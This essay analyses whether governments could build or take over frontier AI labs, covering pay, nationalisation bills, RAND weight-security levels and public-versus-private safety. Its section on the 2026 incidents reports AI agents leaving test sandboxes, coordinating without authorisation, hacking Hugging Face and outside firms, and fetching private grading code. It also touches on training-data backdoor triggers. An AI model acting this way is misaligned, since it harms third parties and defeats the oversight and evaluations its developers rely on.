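Most American civil servants are on a pay scale that stops at just under $200,000 a year. An average OpenAI employee who moved to the top of that scale would give up more than $1.3 million a year in stock alone.

A government that could afford the compute could still afford the salaries, which would be small by comparison. Paying 500 specialists $1.5 million a year each would cost a public laboratory $750 million annually, or about 3 percent of what OpenAI probably spends on research compute. The harder problem is political, because ministers would have to defend paying an engineer nearly four times the US president's salary.

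A smaller project could afford fewer staff. If EFAI spent all €160 million of its annual private funding on staff, it could employ 320 people at €500,000 each, the figure the Centre for Future Generations assumed. If it paid each person the equivalent of OpenAI's average stock award, it could employ about 120.

Companies also make it expensive to leave. Employees usually receive their stock in instalments over several years and lose the rest if they resign. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, but also says that OpenAI has shortened the wait for stock for new employees. People who already own their stock lose less by leaving, and some are rich enough to afford a large pay cut.

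### Ways round the pay scale

A contractor-operated laboratory such as Los Alamos can pay its scientists more than the civil service can because they work for the contractor. Federal law caps how much of each contractor employee's pay the government will reimburse, at about $670,000 in 2025. The contractor can pay more from its own funds, and an agency head can make exceptions for scientists and engineers with skills the government needs. The United States could probably pay most engineers competitive salaries this way, though not the people Meta pursued.

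Special pay authorities let an agency pay more than the normal scale for particular jobs. One law allows salaries of about $250,000 for posts that need exceptional expertise, or more if the president approves, but it covers only 800 posts across the government. Under separate rules for health scientists, Anthony Fauci of NIH earned more than $430,000 in 2020, when the president's salary was $400,000. An agency could use these rules to hire a chief scientist and a few team leaders, but it could not staff a whole laboratory unless Congress expanded them.

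Non-profits can also pay high salaries. OpenAI was a non-profit in 2016, when it paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million. This is public because American non-profits must disclose their highest salaries. EFAI will be a non-profit too, so its founders could pay well if they were willing to defend the salaries.

An employee on secondment works for the government for a fixed period and then returns to their employer. American universities and non-profits can lend staff to federal agencies for up to four years. In June 2025, the US Army made four technology executives, including Kevin Weil of OpenAI, part-time officers in its reserve. In December 2025, the Trump administration began recruiting about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms, at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year.

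Short appointments suit advice and testing better than building a frontier model, because a team that loses half its members every year has to keep training new people. Staff on loan from a company also have a reason not to upset it, which matters if the public laboratory is supposed to help regulate that company. Governments hire slowly too, and *A critique of the call for public AI* (Lockwood, 2024) describes six months as a very short time for government but a very long time in the AI industry.

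### What the UK AI Security Institute attracted

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a public body can recruit AI experts without matching company pay. The government set it up in 2023 to test frontier models and study how to make them safe. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had worked on governance at OpenAI. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff.

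The institute's job advertisements that year offered up to £145,000, or about an eighth of OpenAI's average stock award. More than half of that pay was a special allowance on top of a normal civil service salary. Even with the allowance, candidates could earn far more elsewhere. Many recruits must therefore have joined for other reasons. The institute can offer access to companies' unreleased models, time on public supercomputers and a chance to influence government policy.

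The institute does not train frontier models, however. Its success shows that governments can attract people who test models or do safety research, but it is weak evidence that they can attract engineers who know how to run a training job on 100,000 chips. The institute also loses people to the companies, including Tomek Korbak, who worked there on methods of controlling AI systems and later moved to OpenAI.

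### Mission, computing power and freedom to publish

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, argues that many leading researchers care about more than money. Senior employees left OpenAI over disagreements about safety and founded Anthropic, which looked like a poor financial decision at the time. OpenAI itself, jhallard notes, attracted excellent researchers as a non-profit, when it could offer little financial upside. Sutskever's salary suggests that both idealism and high pay drew researchers there, but Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said in 2016 that he had turned down offers of two to three times his market value to join.

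Computing power strongly attracts academics but does little to attract people already at the frontier. If EFAI had 320 researchers, each would have the equivalent of about 36 chips running continuously. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had research compute equivalent to more than 200 H100 chips per employee, including lawyers and salespeople.

A public laboratory may have a clearer advantage in publishing. Companies have become more secretive as competition has grown. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish work that might help competitors. A researcher who wants credit for discoveries might accept lower pay at a laboratory that lets them publish. A secret effort like the Manhattan Project could not let its staff publish, and its security vetting would rule out some of the foreign researchers that American companies rely on.

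### The departures of autumn 2026

Some safety researchers have already left the leading companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when needed, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* by Digital Market Reports.

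On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

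The day before that announcement, Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, and runs LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer kinds of AI. His call could give a public project more people to recruit, since those who leave for reasons of conscience may not want to join another company.

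But five departures are few for a project that needs hundreds of people, and most of the five specialised in safety. A laboratory also needs engineers who prepare data, design models and keep the chips working. Those who left over safety would probably refuse to join a government project founded to win a race. To attract them, a public laboratory could give staff a contractual right to speak to outside evaluators and to report dangerous experiments to parliament.

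If many safety-minded people followed Bengio's advice, the companies would have fewer employees who might notice a problem and object. That would be worthwhile only if the people who left could do more from outside, for example by helping a regulator find violations.

### Proposals for a public stake

A government that took over an AI company would get its staff, chips and models together, and in 2026 this idea moved into mainstream American politics. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill on 2 June and introduced it on 18 June that would give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies through a one-time tax paid in stock. The fund holding the stock would be worth about $7 trillion, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

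The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in revenue from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. A company that also did other business would have to separate it from the AI business within 90 days. A company would still owe the tax if it moved its headquarters abroad but Americans continued to run it. A seven-member commission would manage the fund, with no more than four members from one party and one seat for an AI safety expert. These details come from a summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

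The commission would cast the public's votes and choose directors for each company's board, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders asked for equal representation on the boards. He wants the commission to be able to block harmful developments, so the bill is partly a safety measure. CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

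The commission's influence might shrink because the fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year, and fast-growing companies rarely pay large dividends. If the fund had to sell 5 percent of its shares every year to cover the payout, its stake would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent after ten years.

President Trump also likes the idea of public ownership but prefers voluntary stakes (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026). On 5 June he told reporters that a stake would make the public partners in the AI "revolution". Sam Altman of OpenAI had privately suggested a government stake to officials well before Sanders's announcement (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) points out that no legal mechanism for such a stake existed. David Sacks, Trump's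 former AI adviser, opposed Sanders's bill because he thought nationalisation would fuse corporate and government power.

In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5 percent of the company, a stake worth about $42.6 billion according to a report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) noted that the talks were at a very early stage and that OpenAI wanted other developers to give similar stakes. The proposal came days after Washington had delayed the release of the company's GPT-5.6 model, according to Tom's Hardware. The offer seems to have resulted from leverage the government already had.

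### Nationalisation after a crash

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the government should take full ownership of the two companies if investors lose faith in them and they fail. They say that frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are nearly as good.

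The proposal would split each company in two. A public research organisation, like the national laboratories, would develop the models under congressional supervision. Public utilities would run the data centres, as local authorities supply water or electricity. The new owners could then limit large training runs according to their costs and benefits to the public, instead of competing to impress investors.

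Schneier and Nathan Sanders would bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service and let those who object leave. A crash would make this less risky, because other companies couldn't pay as much either. But if Google survived with its advertising income intact, it could hire the best people from both failed companies.

The condition for their plan is far from met. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Buying a healthy company would cost much more than rescuing a failed one, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes. At its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI would cost the same as 17 years of compute spending at its 2026 rate.

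### Equity, merger and outright control

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that the term "nationalisation" can obscure as much as it clarifies. People use it for all of these arrangements, which give a government very different amounts of leverage.

Equity alone may give a government very little control over a company. The US government acquired 9.9 percent of Intel in August 2025 by converting grants into shares, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It has more say over US Steel through a "golden share", which carries no large financial stake but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. A golden share in an AI company could let officials block the release of a model that had failed its safety tests.

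Under Anthropic's planned share structure, even a large stake might not give a government control. After the company goes public, one special share owned by its founders will carry 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and an independent trust will be able to choose most of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A government that bought every ordinary voting share would have 49.9 percent of the votes and could not choose a majority of the board. Senator Sanders's bill would take half of a company's equity in proportion to its outstanding shares, so officials would have to decide how to handle the special share, which they cannot split.

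Ownership also gives the government a reason to regulate the company leniently. If a safety rule reduced a company's value by $10 billion, a government with a 5 percent stake would lose $500 million and one with a 50 percent stake would lose $5 billion. Axios points out that a stake in OpenAI would give officials a financial interest in deciding whether to limit the release of its models. Sanders's commission would face the same conflict, because the bill would require it to promote both public safety and financial solvency.

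In a merger like those Brundage and Belfield describe, the companies might remain private, in which case the government would gain no votes. It could still attach safety rules to the antitrust permission the companies would need. Control over that permission would give the government much more leverage before the merger than afterwards, when splitting up the combined team would be slow and expensive.

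Outright control gives a government the most power. It could replace the managers, cancel a training run or order more safety research. The US government would almost certainly need Congress's approval to take control. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress.

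| Arrangement | What the government could do | Main limit on its leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Small stake | Collect a share of the profits | Few votes, and a financial reason to avoid strict rules |
| Golden share | Veto the decisions listed in the agreement | Cannot order the company to do anything |
| Half of the stock, with board seats | Block many decisions and press for safer policies | Special shares, and pressure to protect the fund's value |
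| Merger of private developers | Set conditions for antitrust permission | Hard to reverse once the teams have combined |
| Outright control | Appoint managers and decide what to train and release | Staff can resign or work less hard |

### Know-how that nobody has written down

The main objection to a takeover is that a government could seize a company's chips, code and model weights but not its employees' knowledge. Writing after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, jhallard argues that developers have no reliable procedure for building a frontier model. An experiment may work very well for reasons nobody understands, or an ordinary training run may fail and take experts weeks to explain. Researchers learn from this experience which results to trust and which ideas to try next.

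Staff can also leave easily, since California does not enforce agreements that ban employees from joining a competitor. In jhallard's imagined scenario, the government forces a company to retrain a model so that it stops refusing military requests. The staff obey but work shorter hours and take twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers resign within a month, and their colleagues have to reorganise and take over systems they don't fully understand. Investors and customers then lose confidence, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

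Meta's experience supports part of the argument. Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind at enormous expense but, when jhallard was writing, had not regained a place among the top American developers. A good team seems to depend on how its members work together, so a public laboratory that hired 50 excellent people one at a time might have the same trouble. Taking over a company would at least give the laboratory a team that already works together.

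The US government once lost the know-how to make a material used in its nuclear weapons. Workers made the secret material, called Fogbank, for a submarine-launched warhead until 1989, and the government then closed the plant. When it tried to make more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process and most of the original workers had gone. The new material didn't work properly at first. Investigators eventually found that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential, which the original workers had never known.

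Los Alamos recovered much faster after the Second World War. J. Robert Oppenheimer and many other senior scientists soon left, but those who remained tested improved bomb designs in 1948. The laboratory could call on some of the departed scientists as consultants, and no private company was competing to hire bomb designers. During the war, very few scientists had resigned over what they were building. One who did was the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left on grounds of conscience in 1944 when he learned that Germany had given up on a bomb. People who believe in a project's purpose may tolerate a good deal of government control.

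After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both took German rocket engineers, rockets and documents. Wernher von Braun and more than 100 colleagues moved to the United States, where many of them worked together for decades and helped build the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. The Soviet authorities forced more than 2,000 German specialists to move east in 1946, learned what they could from them, and later sent them home. Compulsion worked for the Soviet Union partly because its engineers were trying to copy a rocket that already existed. It would work less well at the frontier of AI, where models soon become outdated.

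The closest precedent for Schneier and Nathan Sanders's plan may be Rolls-Royce. The company went bankrupt in 1971 because its new jet engine, the RB211, cost far more to develop than expected. Britain's Conservative government nationalised the aero-engine business. Experienced engineers came out of retirement to help, the engine entered service the following year, and the government sold the company in 1987. In this case public ownership kept the team together because the alternative was a bankrupt employer.

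In these cases staff stayed when they believed in the work or had nowhere better to go. If the US government took over one successful AI company, it would have neither advantage, since the researchers could join a competitor elsewhere in San Francisco. Merging all the leading American developers would remove most of those alternatives, but unhappy researchers could still go abroad, retire on their savings or do less work.

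jhallard concedes that the objection may weaken as AI takes over more of the research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers can resist its owner, but one with 15 executives and a largely automated laboratory is much easier to control. Such automation is central to Anthropic's business plan, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its share prospectus. If it succeeds, a government that waited would risk less of the company's know-how by taking it over, but it would also have fewer employees inside the company who could refuse a dangerous order.

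## Protecting a public lab from theft and espionage

Even if a government controlled a public laboratory's money, chips and staff, a spy could still steal the laboratory's models. A foreign intelligence service that copied the model weights could run the model without following the laboratory's safety rules. The government would have no leverage over the thief because it could no longer withhold the model.

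### What spies could steal or damage

The weights are the most obvious target, because they give a thief the result of expensive training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, notes that GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that many safeguards are part of the weights. A thief could therefore remove them and pass on a model that answered dangerous questions.

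Training methods are harder to protect than weights, because an important idea may fit into a few sentences, while a frontier model's weights fill terabytes. Experts at a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues said that such ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The team's paper, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), reports that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer that stole methods two years ahead of its own could train an equally good model with an eighth of the compute. A stolen method is useful only to a developer with the chips and engineers to apply it, but that developer can also apply it to every later model.

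An attacker may also want to damage a model. A spy could slip altered text into the training data to make the finished model misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore aims to protect the integrity and availability of a developer's systems as well as its secrets. It is designed for attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Many of the same defences would help contain AI agents like those that got out of test environments in 2026.

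A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without a break-in by training its own model on the first model's answers, which is called distillation. The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) report in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, did this to American models. They sent millions of requests, often through intermediaries that hid who was asking. A public lab could prevent this by keeping its best model to itself, but the public would then get less for its money.

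### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed roughly 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. They then set out five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
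|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Strict limits on access, software that makes copying harder, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors, four layers |
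| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for the weights, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting through each layer of security. Two layers would let through a quarter of attacks, four about 6 percent, and eight about 0.4 percent. But these figures hold only if the layers are independent. If the attacker bribed an administrator who could open five of the eight, only three would remain, and the attacker's chance of success would rise to 12.5 percent.

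The limit on outgoing data works because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. If its computers could send out only 10 kilobytes a second, a thief would need more than six years to copy the model over the network. That rate allows about 2,500 tokens of text a second, which might be enough for a small research team, but a billion users receiving 500 tokens a day each would need about two terabytes a day, as much data as the weights. A public laboratory with few outside users could therefore guard its weights more tightly than a company with a popular chatbot.

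RAND concluded in 2024 that security level 5 (SL5) was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed more about the top levels than the lower ones. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Where the leading companies stand

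Security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), which describes a Financial Times report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its defences were not good enough to stop sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques.

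The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. It describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model without permission is less serious than copying its weights, but the breach shows how a supplier can undermine a developer's precautions.

Competition discourages companies from going much further. Rosen said that better security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting what employees can see, both of which could slow development. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, Anthropic (2026) warned that the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action, and cited RAND's finding on SL5. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some of its earlier commitments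 make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind.

In the earlier inequality, the cost of compliance, *C*, therefore includes a careful company's falling behind its rivals. A rule that applied to all the leading developers would lower *C*. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

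### What a government can add

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI companies are already hiring people from US intelligence to resist foreign spies. Former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit informants, but they no longer have access to their agency's current files, and a company can't tap a suspected spy's phone or expel a diplomat. A government's counter-intelligence service can warn a laboratory that a foreign agent is approaching one of its employees, and can sometimes arrest the agent.

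Governments can also vet staff more thoroughly than companies can, because they can check candidates against intelligence records that no private employer can see. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of private vetting. For the most sensitive jobs, a company would interview the candidate and their references, and nobody would work alone in the most secure areas. Thiergart and colleagues consider this the best that private employers can feasibly do, but they are unsure whether it is enough to reach SL5.

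Intelligence agencies have long experience building secure sites. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals and sounds, and its power use changes as it works. Spies can sometimes reconstruct secret data from these traces, so agencies shield their rooms and control everything that goes in or out. The draft SL5 standard adapts the US government's rules for such rooms to AI data centres.

A government can also share secret information about threats. Rosen wants the US government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and specialist help. In a public example, the agencies' warning about distillation named the companies involved and described how they avoided detection.

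Companies can't buy most of this help elsewhere, so a government could offer it to them if they followed safety rules in return, even if it had no lab of its own. But the offer would appeal only to companies that wanted SL4 or SL5 protection, and the leading developers have earned tens of billions of dollars without it. If a law required those levels, the companies would need the government's help much more.

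### The Gladstone report

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes in detail what it would take to secure a national project. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, an American firm that works on AI and national security, spent a year on the study and interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces soldiers.

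The Harrises believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all tasks, may arrive soon. They expect it to be a weapon that could give a permanent advantage to the first country to control it, and they want that country to be the United States. If they are right, almost any spending on security is worthwhile. Someone who expects slower progress, or expects several countries to reach superintelligence together, would still want better security but might not accept the delays and restrictions it would bring.

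They conclude that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. Company insiders told them that foreign states regularly stole model weights. One researcher described a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all its work.

The Harrises also visited a data centre with former special forces soldiers. One thought he could destroy a key component for under $20,000. The site's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months, during which the $2 billion facility would be out of action.

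Another weak point is a small chip that monitors a server's temperature and power, even when the main machine is off. An attacker who controlled this chip would have privileged access to the server. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of these chips, and the Harrises expect China to have targeted it already.

The Harrises want intelligence agencies to help design new data centres from the start, because builders probably can't adapt existing ones to SL5. Engineers would begin with a prototype as small as eight AI chips, let expert attackers look for weaknesses, and fix these before building anything larger. The government would also help move the production of critical parts to the United States and pay for a safer replacement for the ASPEED chip. One expert told them that even SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years.

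Outsiders can't check much of this, because most of the sources are anonymous and the Harrises blacked out many passages that describe attacks and remedies. No public evidence shows that China has penetrated every leading developer. But RAND's analysis and Anthropic's own admission agree with the claim that the companies' defences are too weak to stop a capable state. The Harrises also list steps the United States could take without a national project, so their evidence is a stronger argument for more government involvement in security than for a government laboratory.

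### One large target

A public project could also make theft more damaging. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns that a centralised American project without enough caution and security might harm national security more than the present arrangement does. She recommends that the project have a detailed plan in case its weights are stolen. State control doesn't guarantee protection against theft. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

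Suppose that five companies each have a 30 percent chance of losing their weights to a foreign state, and that the thefts are independent. The state would have about an 83 percent chance of getting at least one frontier model. Adding an equally vulnerable public laboratory would raise this to about 88 percent.

If the five companies merged into one project, the state could send all five of its teams against that single target. If each team still had an independent 30 percent chance of success, the overall risk of theft would again be 83 percent, and a successful thief would get the best methods of all five companies. If better security cut each team's chance to 10 percent, the overall risk would fall to about 41 percent. A merger therefore makes theft less likely only if the project improves its defences faster than rivals increase their efforts.

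Rivals would probably try harder to steal from a national project, because its existence would show them how much the government valued the technology. Secrecy can have the same effect. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme.

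### Soviet spies in the atomic project

The Manhattan Project had armed guards, censored mail and an army counter-intelligence service, but Soviet agents still obtained the design of the plutonium bomb. Their best source was Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled the Nazis to Britain and become a British subject. He was already passing secrets to the Soviet Union when he joined the British team on the project. British officials had cleared him, and the Americans relied on that clearance. In June 1945 Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the bomb.

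A multinational AI project would face the same problem, because its security would depend on the member with the least careful vetting. The plan from the Centre for Future Generations allows for up to 33 founding members. Each would need to trust the clearances the others issued, or pay for a common vetting service with access to all their records.

Excluding foreigners would not have stopped espionage at Los Alamos. Theodore Hall, a physicist who joined at 18, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, also passed secrets to the Soviet Union, and both were Americans from New York. The Harrises worry about the many Chinese citizens at American AI companies, although they note that China also recruits US citizens. A ban based on nationality would exclude many good researchers and still miss spies like Hall.

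Fuchs and Hall could learn so much partly because Los Alamos was unusually open internally. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. Oppenheimer persuaded him to let the scientists discuss the whole problem at regular meetings, because they could not design the bomb efficiently without sharing ideas. An AI laboratory would also have to choose whether to restrict knowledge of its training methods or let its researchers discuss them freely.

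The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. They had the design four years before the test, but they still had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium. Similarly, someone who stole an AI training method would still need the chips to use it, while someone who stole a model's weights could start using the model almost at once.

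### The conflict with CERN's openness

Many supporters of a CERN for AI want the published results and visiting scientists that CERN is known for, but both make a laboratory hard to guard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top two levels of protection for training methods to involve government-style vetting, isolated workplaces and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Such limits would make a public laboratory much less appealing to academics.

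Spreading a project across several countries is also hard to reconcile with the draft SL5 standard, which requires each protected area that holds weights to be inside a single building. Staff would have to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impractical to train one model in several places. A European project that combined its members' supercomputers would therefore have trouble reaching SL5. EFAI would also have to separate its work from other users' work on the public machines.

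Secrecy would also keep outside scientists from finding safety problems that the laboratory's staff missed. But if the laboratory published the results of its safety tests, a rival might learn which approaches work.

### A secure core with an open outer part

One compromise is to put the most dangerous work behind strong barriers and leave the rest open. The in-house teams and partial memberships that the Centre for Future Generations proposes would do this, as would Hausenloy and colleagues' plan to limit the most advanced research to a few countries.

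The draft SL5 standard would keep model weights in the innermost area of the laboratory, where only programs that staff had tested and approved could run. Most researchers would work outside that area, on a wider network that would still have no connection to the internet. RAND suggests giving authorised users a narrow interface through which they can work with a model but can't easily copy it. A public laboratory could give visiting scientists the same kind of interface, so that they could test a model's behaviour without handling its weights.

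Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a developer could protect its weights and its methods at different security levels, such as the fourth for weights and the second for methods. Researchers could then talk fairly freely while the finished models stayed more tightly secured. This would suit a laboratory that mainly feared misuse of its models, but it would be much less suitable for an American project to outpace China, because China has the engineers and many of the chips needed to use stolen methods.

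Someone would still have to decide which findings could leave the core. The US government faced this question in August 1945, when it published the Smyth Report, an official history of the atomic project. The report explained the general science but left out the engineering details, and scientists used it as a guide to what they could discuss in public. It also revealed to the Soviet Union which ways of making bomb material had worked. A paper on AI safety could help a rival in the same way by mentioning that an unusual training method had succeeded.

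A laboratory that publishes its weights, as the Apertus team did, has no reason to guard them against theft, but it still has to protect its copies from tampering. EFAI may not need a secure core for some years if its early models are well behind the frontier. But secure buildings and chips take years to design and build, so its founders would have to start long before they had a model that needed them.

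## Whether a public lab would be safer than a private one

Strong security would make it harder for outsiders to steal a public laboratory's models, but the laboratory's own staff could still cause an accident. Some supporters expect a public laboratory to have fewer accidents than a company. They argue that companies skimp on safety because they want profits and a larger share of the market. A public laboratory has no shareholders and can survive without customers, so it should take fewer risks. The Centre for Future Generations used this argument in favour of a non-profit. Competition between AI projects can indeed be strong enough to make them neglect safety, according to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*

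This argument leaves out what an accident would cost the laboratory itself. Let *G* be what a laboratory gains from a shortcut, *q* the extra chance of an accident, and *L* the laboratory's own loss if the accident happens. A laboratory that considers only its own interests takes the shortcut when

*G* > *q* × *L*.

Suppose skipping a test adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a serious accident. A company would earn $100 million more by skipping it and launching sooner, and an accident would cost the company $5 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. The expected loss is only $50 million, so the company skips the test. A public laboratory gains less from an early launch, perhaps a political success that its managers value at $20 million. But it can't go bankrupt, and the treasury would pay most of the damages. If an accident would cost the laboratory only $1 billion, its expected loss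 is $10 million, and it skips the test too.

If the accident would also do $50 billion of harm to other people, neither lab should have skipped the test. Public ownership removes the profit from a shortcut, which lowers *G*, but it may also protect managers from the consequences of an accident, which lowers *L*.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Some of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had communicated without authorisation. METR found that about 700 joined the attack, and that they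 seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company disclosed this in its technical report on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. That excluded 19 July, when five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*.

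Other developers had similar accidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports a similar admission from Meta, and The Indian Express reports that Google confirmed its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies.

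These incidents are good evidence that private developers took too little care, but weaker evidence that profit was the reason. A public laboratory could also misconfigure a network or overlook a warning. The best sign of commercial pressure is that better precautions take time. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, OpenAI has tightened the security of its test environment and says this will slow its research.

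Companies may also take more care over their products than over their internal tests, because customers see only the products. According to the news site CyberScoop, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. Another, innocent explanation is that testers often remove safeguards on purpose to find out what a model can do.

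OpenAI did face consequences from state governments. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to demand more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The states would have found it much harder to act against a federal laboratory, because a state can regulate the federal government only where Congress has clearly allowed it.

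### Public utilities and environmental law

American governments run many power plants, hospitals and water utilities that do the same work as private ones and must obey the same environmental laws. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared the two to test whether public operators comply more often. They examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the water utilities.

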